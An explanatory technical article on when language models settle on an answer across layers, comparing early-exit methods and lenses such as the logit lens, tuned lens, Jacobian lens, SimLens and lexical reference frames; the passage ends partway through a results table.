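# When a language model settles on its answer: what early exits and intermediate-layer decoding show

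## What does it mean for a model to settle on an answer at a layer?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". To write a sentence, the model predicts a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Each run passes every token through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest, and the prediction comes out at the top. Often the eventual prediction can already be read several layers below the top. Whether the model has "settled" by then depends on the definition, and researchers use the word, and related terms such as "saturated" and "committed", in several senses that can point to different layers.

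### How a transformer arrives at a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2), and each layer then revises that vector. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state. A layer revises it in two steps. Attention brings in information from the same position and from earlier ones, never from later ones, and a feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position by itself. Both steps add their output to the vector that came in. With $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell+1}$ for everything the next layer computes,

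$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_{\ell+1}(h_\ell).$$

The running sum at one position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the field its picture of the stream as a shared channel, which all layers read from and write to. Applying the equation repeatedly, up to the last layer $L$, gives

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1}).$$

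So the hidden state after any layer is literally one of the terms that add up to the last one.

After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 in GPT-2). The result is a score $z_v$ for every token $v$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

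The unembedding matrix can be applied at any layer, because every hidden state has the same length as the final one. The unembedding is also linear, so each layer's update to the residual stream adds to or subtracts from the tokens' scores, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. (Most models rescale the state just before the unembedding, so this holds only up to the rescaling.) An update that raises one token's score by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged multiplies that token's odds against every other token by about 2.7. The logit lens unembeds an intermediate hidden state without the remaining updates, which gives a guess at the output. It is the simplest example of a lens, meaning any method that turns an intermediate hidden state into a ranking or probability distribution over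 tokens. The distribution a lens gives for one hidden state is called a reading.

An intermediate state can be multiplied by the unembedding, but that does not make the result meaningful. Ordinary training fits only the last state to the unembedding. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that intermediate layers may organise their information quite differently.

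### Early exit

Early exit means taking the output from an intermediate layer and skipping the layers above it. Its original purpose was to save computation, since a model normally runs every layer for every output token, however easy the token. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) tested how much of this computation could be skipped in an eight-layer model that summarised news articles. An oracle stopped the model at the earliest layer whose top token matched the last layer's. The model then used 1.53 layers per token on average, and its summaries scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, compared with 38.32 for the full model.

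No deployed system can work this way, because the oracle has to run every layer to find where the model could have stopped. A real system needs an exit rule, a test that uses only the layers computed so far to decide whether to stop. Geva and colleagues built one for a 16-layer model. It saved 20% of the computation on average, and the exit gave the same token as the full model in 94.1% of cases. In the other 5.9%, later layers would have changed the token, so meeting an exit rule doesn't guarantee that the model has settled on its answer.

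### One prediction, four settling layers

In this invented example, an eight-layer model completes "The capital of Australia is", and a lens gives these readings at the last position.

| Layer | Top token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.20 |
| 2 | a | 0.15 |
| 3 | Canberra | 0.30 |
| 4 | Sydney | 0.40 |
| 5 | Canberra | 0.45 |
| 6 | Canberra | 0.60 |
| 7 | Canberra | 0.92 |
| 8 (output) | Canberra | 0.80 |

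Layers 3, 5, 6 and 7 all have some claim to be the one where the model settled.

In the invented model, Canberra first ranks top at layer 3. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, record a similar measure, the earliest layer at which the eventual token's rank crosses a chosen threshold, and treat it as the minimum computation the token requires. First appearance can date settling too early. In the example, Sydney replaces Canberra at the top one layer later. A very common token can also rank first early simply because it is common, and Gupta and colleagues find the earliest readings full of such tokens. If the example sentence had continued with "the", first appearance would have put settling at layer 1, before the model had done much with Australia. They also recorded the last time a token crosses the threshold, and the two measures gave similar qualitative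 results in their data.

Canberra stays on top from layer 5 onward, so layer 5 is the saturation layer, the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token stays the same up to the output. Geva and colleagues introduced the idea and call the change to the final top token a saturation event. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they found that 34.15% of predictions reached their final top token only at the last layer. *Looking Beyond the Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from the 48-layer GPT2-XL in which "toy" takes first place at layer 44 and keeps it, "ball" becomes fixed in second place at layer 45, and "ribbon" becomes fixed in third at layer 46. The ranking below the top token can therefore still change after a prediction has saturated.

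The same idea has an older name, prediction depth, which comes from research on image classifiers. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, had no vocabulary to decode into, so they compared an image's hidden state at each layer with those of the training images and used the 30 nearest to determine that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the first layer at which this prediction matches the network's final one and continues to match at every later layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, applied the definition to language models, using a lens instead of nearest neighbours. For language models, "prediction depth" and "saturation layer" therefore mean the same thing.

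Gupta and colleagues use a milder test, the flip rate, which is the share of top-ranked tokens at a layer that differ from the model's final choice. At layer 3 the invented model's top token matches its final choice, so this prediction doesn't count as a flip there, even though the top token later changes to Sydney and back. Over many predictions, the share that has not yet saturated at a layer is always at least as large as the flip rate at that layer, and it may be much larger.

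Engineers mostly use confidence to decide when to stop. The rule of Schuster and colleagues stops at the first layer whose confidence score reaches a threshold. If the score is the top token's probability, a threshold of 0.9 stops the invented model at layer 7, two layers after saturation, and saves one layer. A threshold of 0.35 stops it at layer 4, with the wrong city. A threshold of 0.25 stops it at layer 3, with the correct answer, Canberra, so a lower threshold can do better by luck on a single prediction. Confidence also need not rise steadily, and in this example it drops from 0.92 to 0.80 at the last layer. But it can be computed without running the later layers, whereas first appearance and saturation can be identified only once the final token is known.

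Testing the remaining sense of "settle" requires a second run of the model. Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another input to show how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with Paris, and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with Rome. If putting a state from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, at the same layer and position, makes the model answer Paris, then that state was causally sufficient for that answer in the Colosseum run.

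For the invented model, suppose we take the state at the last position of the Australia prompt and put it into a run on "The capital of France is". Suppose also that the answer stays Paris with states from layers 1 to 5 and first changes to Canberra with the state from layer 6. The transplant can fail at layer 5, even though the lens already ranks Canberra first there, because the earlier positions of the second run still hold information about France, and attention in layers 6 to 8 can bring it in. That may be enough to overturn Canberra's lead of 0.45. A state moved after layer 8 goes straight into the unembedding, so the answer has to be Canberra. Only the first layer at which the transplant works is therefore informative, and it can change with the prompt that receives the state.

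Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this sort on Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. They moved states from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a letter from A to D. When they transplanted the states at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Past a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. They recorded only which set of options the answer came from, so the results show at what depth the kind of answer was set, but not when the particular answer became fixed.

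The top token is a coarse summary of a reading, and many studies compare whole distributions. The KL divergence of a reading $q$ from the final distribution $p$, $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$, is zero when the two are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Entropy, $-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$, measures how spread out a single distribution is, from zero when one token has all the probability to a maximum when every token is equally likely. If we group all tokens other than Canberra together, the readings at layers 5, 6 and 7 have KL divergences of 0.37, 0.13 and 0.10 bits from the output, so the distribution keeps changing after the top token has stopped changing. With the same grouping, the entropy is 0.40 bits at layer 7 and 0.72 bits in the output, so the rule that stops when the distribution is concentrated would stop at a layer where it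 is more concentrated than in the output.

### Agreement, correctness and use

None of these measures uses the fact that Canberra is the capital. If the invented model had kept Sydney on top from layer 4 to the end, its saturation layer would have been 4, one layer earlier than before, and its answer would have been wrong. Agreement with the final output is therefore different from correctness, though the two may be correlated. Baldock and colleagues found that image classifiers were more often right when the prediction depth was small, but this tendency across many inputs doesn't guarantee that any one prediction is right.

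Research on models that write out some reasoning before they answer shows that a model can settle on a wrong answer. These studies look at the written token, rather than the layer, at which the answer becomes stable. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, simple arithmetic questions with a yes-or-no verdict at the end of a fixed template. At every token before the verdict, they computed how much more probability the model gave to "yes" than to "no". On the task of judging whether one sum was larger than another, the model was right 84.4% of the time. Whenever its preference stabilised before the verdict, it matched the verdict. In eight of the wrong cases, the preference had stabilised on the wrong answer, on average 18.63 tokens before that answer could be read in the text.

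Definitions of commitment differ on whether the answer must be correct. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed from the first point in its reasoning after which every direct answer it gives is correct. Under this definition, a model that fixes on a wrong answer at once and never changes it is not committed, though it would be under the definition of Zhang and colleagues. A reader comparing figures for "commitment" across papers has to check which definition each paper uses.

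A further standard is that the model causally uses the decoded answer, which a reading alone cannot establish. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state may contain information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. A lens may still decode that information, and so may a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some label. Patching gives better evidence of causal use because researchers change the computation and observe what follows. But it transplants the whole vector, including whatever the lens failed to decode. If patching the state from layer 6 into the France prompt makes the model answer Canberra, something in that state is sufficient for the answer, but it need not be the component that made Canberra rank first in the reading. When Zhang and colleagues altered hidden states directly, the measured preference between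 "yes" and "no" shifted, but the answer the model went on to write did not reliably change with it.

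## How is an intermediate state turned into a prediction?

The readings in the Canberra example came from an unspecified lens. Real lenses can read the same state differently, because each makes its own assumption about the layers it leaves out. Four common methods share one formula. They apply a fixed map to the hidden state and then the model's own last steps, the rescaling (written "norm") and the unembedding $W_U$:

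$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ stand in for all the layers above layer $\ell$. Each layer has its own pair, which stays the same for every prompt and position. The methods differ only in how they choose this pair.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no fitting. Its matrix is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and its vector is zero:

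$$q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

This amounts to setting all the later layers' contributions to zero.

The method comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, who tried it on the 48-layer GPT-2 with text from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right kind, and later layers improved on it. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to "oregressive". By the middle layers, the eventual top token was usually among the leading candidates, even if another still ranked first. One exception was a prompt that repeated a phrase ending in "plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word came to the top only in the very last layers, even though the task only required copying.

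The post also reported that the readings almost never looked like the input token, as if the model discarded its input after one layer. An addendum qualified this by noting that the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high for so large a vocabulary.

A model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and undo the rotation before the end. Its outputs would be the same, but the logit lens would return gibberish until the rotation was undone. The lens works on GPT-2 anyway, and nostalgebraist gives two reasons. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so keeping the same coordinates is easiest to learn. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both are tendencies of training and may be weaker in other models.

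Zero is also an odd substitute for the later layers' contribution, because they may well add a constant amount rather than averaging to zero. For example, if a model's later layers raise the score of "the" by 5 on every prompt, the earlier layers don't need to supply that 5. The logit lens leaves it out, so it will undervalue "the" in every reading.

Belrose and colleagues found that the lens can fail badly. They applied an extended version, which runs the state through the model's last layer before unembedding it, to GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers. It gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in their example text. On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers. A saturation layer based on such readings would be late even if the model had computed its answer early.

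They also measured the lens's bias, its systematic preference for some tokens. They averaged the lens's predictions at one layer over many positions, did the same for the model's outputs, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. An unbiased lens would score zero even if it were wrong about individual prompts, because its errors would cancel out. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens scored around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the outputs of Pythia-160M differ from those of Pythia-12B, a model 75 times larger, by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

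With a bias that large, some of the change in the predictions between layers comes from the lens, which weakens the case that the model is updating its guess as evidence comes in. If a lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, anyone can predict, without looking at the prompt, that this probability will rise in later layers.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues keeps the logit lens and learns $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. The vector $b_\ell$ adds the constant that the later layers would have added. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for representational drift, the tendency of a model to represent the same feature differently at different layers. To show this drift, they compared how the coordinates of the hidden state vary together at each layer of Pythia-12B. These patterns were less alike the farther apart the layers were, and the last layer often differed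 sharply from the ones before it. They had to exclude two coordinates with enormous variance, which first appear at layer 4, because these hid the trend.

Training adjusts the map so that its reading $q_\ell$ comes as close as possible to the model's own final distribution $p$, on average over a large body of text:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big].$$

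The model stays frozen. Fitting took 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

This objective doesn't use the true next token, which limits what the map can learn for itself. Suppose a model wrongly gives Sydney a probability of 0.8 as the capital of Australia. The tuned lens minimises its loss by also giving Sydney 0.8. A probe trained on correct answers would lower its loss by favouring Canberra, and with enough training data it might learn the fact itself. The researcher would then credit the model with knowledge that is only in the probe. The tuned lens also reuses the model's own unembedding, which keeps it small. For the 48-layer GPT-2, whose states have 1,600 coordinates, $A_\ell$ has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding would have 80 million per layer.

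However, the map can still predict an answer before any layer has computed it, because a state may contain a cue that tends to go with that answer, and the objective rewards using the cue. At the extreme, the map can predict without using the state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the learned matrix did almost nothing, and the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt. The best constant guess under this objective is the model's average output, which consists largely of common tokens. So a tuned-lens reading full of common tokens at an early layer may contain very little information about the prompt.

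The tuned lens does well at what it was designed to do. Belrose and colleagues found that its readings predicted the actual text better than the logit lens's on every family of models they tested, and were much less biased. A map fitted at one layer usually worked at neighbouring layers too, with a modest drop in accuracy. The drop tended to be larger between layers whose coordinates varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between similarity and the drop was −0.78), as we would expect if much of what the matrix corrects is drift.

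The maps also worked on a fine-tuned version of the model they were fitted on. Vicuna-13B is a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B. Maps fitted on LLaMA, combined with Vicuna's own unembedding, did about as well on a set of assistant conversations as maps fitted on Vicuna itself. On general text, the KL divergence from Vicuna's output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. This suggests that one lens might be enough to follow a model through training, but the result comes from a single 2023 chat model, and heavier training could change the representations more.

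Around the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, fitted a simpler map, a linear shortcut. They used ordinary regression from the state at layer $\ell$ to the last hidden state:

$$\min_{A_\ell}\; \sum \|A_\ell h_\ell - h_L\|^2.$$

Trained on 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, the regression beat the logit lens at every layer of the 48-layer GPT-2. Up to layer 44, its top token matched the model's over 20 percentage points more often than the logit lens's did. In the early layers it matched in 28% to 45% of cases, a flip rate of 55% to 72%. The regression is trained to reproduce the whole final vector, so an error in a coordinate that hardly affects any token's score counts as much as an error that changes the top token. The tuned lens's training loss counts only errors that change the predicted distribution. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks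 the shortcut by passing the state through a bottleneck 1% as wide as the state, or 16 numbers for a state of 1,600.

### The Jacobian lens

Both of these maps learn from what tends to accompany a hidden state. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, uses what happens downstream when the state changes. To build it, they run the model on a text, pick a position $t$, and compute how a tiny change in the state at layer $\ell$ would move the last hidden state, at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$, while the text itself stays fixed. The rates of change for one pair of positions form a matrix called the Jacobian. They then average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

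$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

In the general formula, $A_\ell$ is $J_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ is zero. If $J_\ell$ is the identity, the logit lens comes back. (For Sonnet 4.5, they stopped the calculation one layer short of the end, because the last layer sometimes added noise.)

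A single prompt's Jacobian would describe that prompt better than an average does. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that a modified Jacobian can reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly with a linear map, but that map holds for only one input. Averaging deliberately gives up this precision. As an invented example, suppose that pushing the hidden state along the direction that represents Australia raises the score of "Australia" by 1 in each of ten contexts. In just one of them, where the text asks for a capital, the push also raises the score of "Canberra" by 4. The effect on that prompt is larger for "Canberra", but the average effect over the ten contexts is 1 for "Australia" and 0.4 for "Canberra", so the lens decodes the state as "Australia". Averaging mostly removes the effects specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency to say the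 word.

Averaging over future positions means that a token counts whether the state makes it more likely now or twenty tokens later. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation, explains why this helps with the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" (*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, 2026). The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", where "basketball" is unlikely to be the next token, so a lens that decodes only next-token predictions can easily miss it.

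It is less clear how much the future positions contribute. Gurnee and colleagues built one variant that uses only the present position and another that uses only later ones, and they describe the results as fairly consistent. But Nanda argues from the same measurements that most of the gain must come from future tokens, because the present-only variants beat the logit lens only mildly. Those future tokens may often be nearby, though. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the effect. In these pairs, either the two positions were the same or close together, or one of them was among a few special positions that affect, or depend on, many others. A lens built from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects recovered unspoken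 concepts better than the full average did.

It may seem roundabout to compute derivatives when a regression on future states would also give a linear map. Yan and colleagues show that under certain conditions the two are the same. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution and the later state is a function $f$ of the hidden state $h$ alone, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \mathrm{Cov}(f,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1},$$

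and the right-hand side is the slope that regression would find. In a real model the later state also depends on the states at other positions. Call these $c$. They come from the same text as $h$, so they correlate with it. Even if everything is Gaussian, the regression slope then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

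The second term attributes to $h$ effects that come from its surroundings, and the Jacobian omits this term. Nanda makes the related point that regression also captures whatever the model usually computes after it represents basketball, whereas the Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later processing, so its reading stays closer to what the state already contains.

Averaging the Jacobian over all contexts is still crude, so *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the states at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each and combines the eight matrices. A good J-lens doesn't need much data. Gurnee and colleagues found that a J-lens made from ten texts beat both other lenses at recovering unspoken concepts, and Nanda used 25 texts to reproduce several of their findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model.

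### From noise to concepts to the next token

J-lens readings change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues number the layers of Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 and divide them into three bands. Up to about layer 38, the readings are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they tend to name abstract concepts connected with the task. In the last few layers, they switch to the next token.

In one test, researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about an old painting that hung "crookedly" on the wall. At the token "ook" in the middle of that word, the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" and then "seven" at later layers. Only the last few layers gave "edly", the token the model wrote next.

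Several statistics change at about the same depths. In the early layers, the lens's top tokens almost never include the model's next token. The rate at which they do rises slowly through the middle band and jumps near the end. In the middle band, the same top token also tends to persist across neighbouring positions, which is more typical of a topic than of a next-word prediction. The boundaries between bands are less sharp in some models.

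The early noise may mean that the first layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that they hold such content in a form the lens can't decode. Yan and colleagues give some support to the second explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the remaining layers as linear and from treating the states as Gaussian both grow with distance from the output. But something does seem to change in Sonnet 4.5 itself near layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues fed the model blends of two country names and measured, without any lens, where the resulting state lay between the two pure cases. In early layers it followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it was close to one country or the other. So the boundary is more than an artefact of the lens, though this doesn't show that the layers below it hold nothing the model could put into words.

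A small side-by-side test suggests that the pattern is not limited to Claude. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B as it completes "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the middle layers give continuations such as "been" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, and the reading shifts to "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

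The J-lens does not always have such a clear advantage over the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for words that the Italian model Minerva-7B suppresses in its output. In layers between 61% and 94% of the way through the model, the J-lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21.

The J-lens is also biased. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) used it to predict whether a model would choose LEFT, UP, RIGHT or DOWN, by taking whichever word the lens ranked highest. At the layers where direction words registered most strongly, it was right 26.6% of the time for one model and 33.2% for another, compared with about 25% for guessing. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the lens favoured DOWN at 73% to 88% of positions in layers 11 to 16. Trained probes did much better on the same states, so the information was present, but comparing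 the ranks of the four tokens didn't recover it.

A lens fitted at one stage of a model's training may also fit later stages less well. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* applies a single J-lens, fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B, to that model and to three later stages of its training. Using one lens keeps the comparison uniform, but a difference between stages could come from either a change in what the model represents or the lens's poorer fit.

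### Output now and output later

The four methods estimate different quantities. The logit lens gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens applies a linear map to this one state to estimate the model's actual next-token distribution. The linear shortcut estimates the last hidden state, which is then converted into a prediction. The J-lens gives the words that the state makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, but it averages this effect over many other contexts, so it is not a forecast for the current prompt.

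Gurnee and colleagues tested three of the four methods on both kinds of task, and the ranking reversed from one to the other. The tuned lens came closest to the model's next-token distribution at every depth, and the J-lens did worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They also built six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, and checked whether that step appeared among each lens's top tokens. The J-lens did best on all six sets, and the tuned lens generally did worst.

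*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, found that the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2. This is expected given the results on Sonnet 4.5. It is harder to explain away the finding that, at layer 9, the J-lens also gave each of the next five tokens a probability several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. The actual next words are an imperfect test of a general disposition, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the test doesn't settle whether the J-lens is useful on models this small.

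The choice of lens affects any estimate of when a model settles on its answer. Gurnee and colleagues used one prompt that leads to the answer "red" by way of the planet Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens would therefore place the saturation layer earlier than the J-lens would. A flip rate computed from the J-lens would also count "Mars" as a wrong prediction, although it was a correct step towards "red".

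## Does the settling layer depend on how the state is read?

*Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of reading the state of OLMo3-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on the prompt "A review of Boulter's performance in The". The model continues the prompt with "Guardian", which it gives a probability of 0.29, against 0.22 for "Times". Each method was applied to the state at the last position after every fourth layer. With the logit lens, "Guardian" came first from layer 24 on, while the top word at layer 20 was "odor". With the J-lens, "Guardian" came first from layer 20, and with the paper's own method, which runs the state through the model's remaining layers, it came first from layer 16. The model and the prompt were the same each time, so the eight-layer difference comes entirely from how the state was read.

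Methods that run some of the remaining layers usually give a much earlier settling layer than a lens, which replaces those layers with one fixed map. But with these methods it is harder to tell whether the model had settled by that layer, because the extra layers they run may have finished computing the answer.

### Continuing with two tokens

*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of this kind that needs no training. For example, after a 32-layer model has processed a multiple-choice question up to layer 18, SimLens keeps the hidden states of only two tokens, the start token that opens the prompt and a candidate answer token, and runs them through layers 19 to 32. The final state of the answer token then gives a score for each option. The upper layers can still move information between these two positions, but they can no longer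 attend to the question.

On LLaMA-7B and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, SimLens rose above its starting accuracy at layer 14 and reached the full model's accuracy by layer 18. The logit lens's accuracy began to rise only at layer 21 and stayed below that of SimLens until layer 28. These models had some fine-tuning on the tasks, but SimLens also did better than the other readings at most layers of the original LLaMA-7B. Equal accuracy is a looser standard than saturation, because two readings can get the same number of questions right without giving the same answers.

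An earlier version of the paper reported an average gain of 43 percentage points over ordinary decoding at the same layer. That baseline scored 0% at layer 16 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This is far below chance, so the baseline was evidently producing words other than the two allowed answers. The newest version also tests Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the logit lens restricted to the same answer options as SimLens. At their best layers, the two methods then differ by only about one point, and neither is always ahead. SimLens still does better in the middle layers, so it mainly makes the answer readable earlier.

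The reading also depends on the token in the answer position. On ARC, accuracy was 61.4% when Ma and colleagues put the correct option's token there, 48.2% with a wrong option's token and 24.9% with a random vector, which is about what guessing among four options would give. So part of the SimLens result comes from the experimenter's choice of token. Removing the start token had a less consistent effect. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on ARC with LLaMA-7B, but by 38.0 points on HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, with Vicuna-7B.

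SimExit uses SimLens to exit early. Every few layers, a linear map trained to approximate SimLens with little computation estimates the entropy of the prediction. Once the entropy falls below a threshold, the model stops processing the whole prompt and continues with only the two tokens. Over six combinations of model and dataset, the average speedup was 1.15 times at the most accurate thresholds, and 1.40 times if accuracy could fall by up to one point. In one combination, Vicuna-7B on BoolQ, SimExit was slightly slower than the full model. It also works only for single-token answers. In longer outputs, each new token attends to what earlier tokens computed at every layer, and filling in the layers they skipped can take as much time as exiting early saved.

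### A probe against the model's own layers

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared two ways of reading the same hidden state. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs whose result was a single digit. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the correct digit from the hidden state at the last position. They also inserted the same state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce a digit. To remove any general preference for particular digits, they subtracted the scores the model gave each digit on this second prompt without the inserted state.

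On average, the probe first gave the correct digit 10.7 layers before the first layer where the probe and the transplant were both correct. This gap is about 38% of the model's depth, and it ranged from 24% to 42% across 16 models. Part of the gap follows from the definition, because the two can't both be correct before the probe is, even when the transplant gave the correct digit first, as it did in about a quarter of cases.

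A probe may also give the correct answer at an earlier layer because it has learned part of the task itself. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* notes that researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, with some preferring simple probes and others preferring whichever is most accurate. That choice can change the first layer at which the probe gives the correct answer, even when the model is the same.

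A probe can identify the correct answer even when the model ranks another answer higher. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) constructs a model that chooses between labels 0 and 1. Its scores for the two labels are 0 and −2 when the correct label is 0, and 0 and −1 when the correct label is 1. The model always answers 0, but the correct label can be determined from the score for label 1. A probe could therefore be right every time, at every layer, even though the model is wrong whenever the correct label is 1.

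### Lexical reference frames

Gu and colleagues' method, lexical reference frames, controls how much of the remaining computation a reading includes. They run the state at layer $\ell$ through all the model's remaining layers, with the feed-forward steps intact but attention restricted. The order of a frame is the number of times information may pass from one position to another above layer $\ell$.

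- **Order 0** allows no exchange. In place of each layer's real attention output, the frame uses a typical one, which a regression predicts from the position's own state. Gu and colleagues fit this regression once per layer on 256 short texts, without using the model's predictions.
- **Order 1** lets the position attend to earlier positions with the model's own attention. Those earlier positions have themselves moved up at order 0, so they have exchanged nothing with each other since layer $\ell$.
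- **Order 2** lets the earlier positions attend to their own predecessors as well, which have moved up at order 0.
- **Order infinity** withholds nothing, so the reading at every layer is the model's output.

In symbols, the state of position $t$ at layer $k$ in a frame of order $n \ge 1$ is

$$h^{(n)}_k(t) = \mathrm{Layer}_k\Big(h^{(n)}_{k-1}(t),\; \mathrm{Att}_k\big(h^{(n)}_{k-1}(t);\,\{h^{(n-1)}_{k-1}(s)\}_{s<t}\big)\Big).$$

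The earlier positions $s$ are always one order lower than the position that attends to them. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", if no information has yet moved between positions, getting to "basketball" takes two steps. The "Jordan" position must first attend to "Michael" to identify which Jordan the text means, and the last position must then attend to "Jordan" to get "basketball". Order 2 allows both steps, but order 1 allows only the second, so it can give "basketball" only if the model has already completed the first step by layer $\ell$. At order 0, the last position must already hold whatever it needs from the other words.

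Gu and colleagues tested the frames on OLMo3-7B and SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 36 layers. The first two columns of figures below are averages over layers. "Settled" is the average share of layers in the unbroken run, ending at the output, where the reading gives the model's final top token.

| Model | Reading | KL divergence from output (nats) | Agreement on top token | Settled | Skipped by a threshold exit |
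|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Logit lens | 29.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | J-lens | 7.51 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| | Order 0 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| | Order 1 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| | Order 2 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
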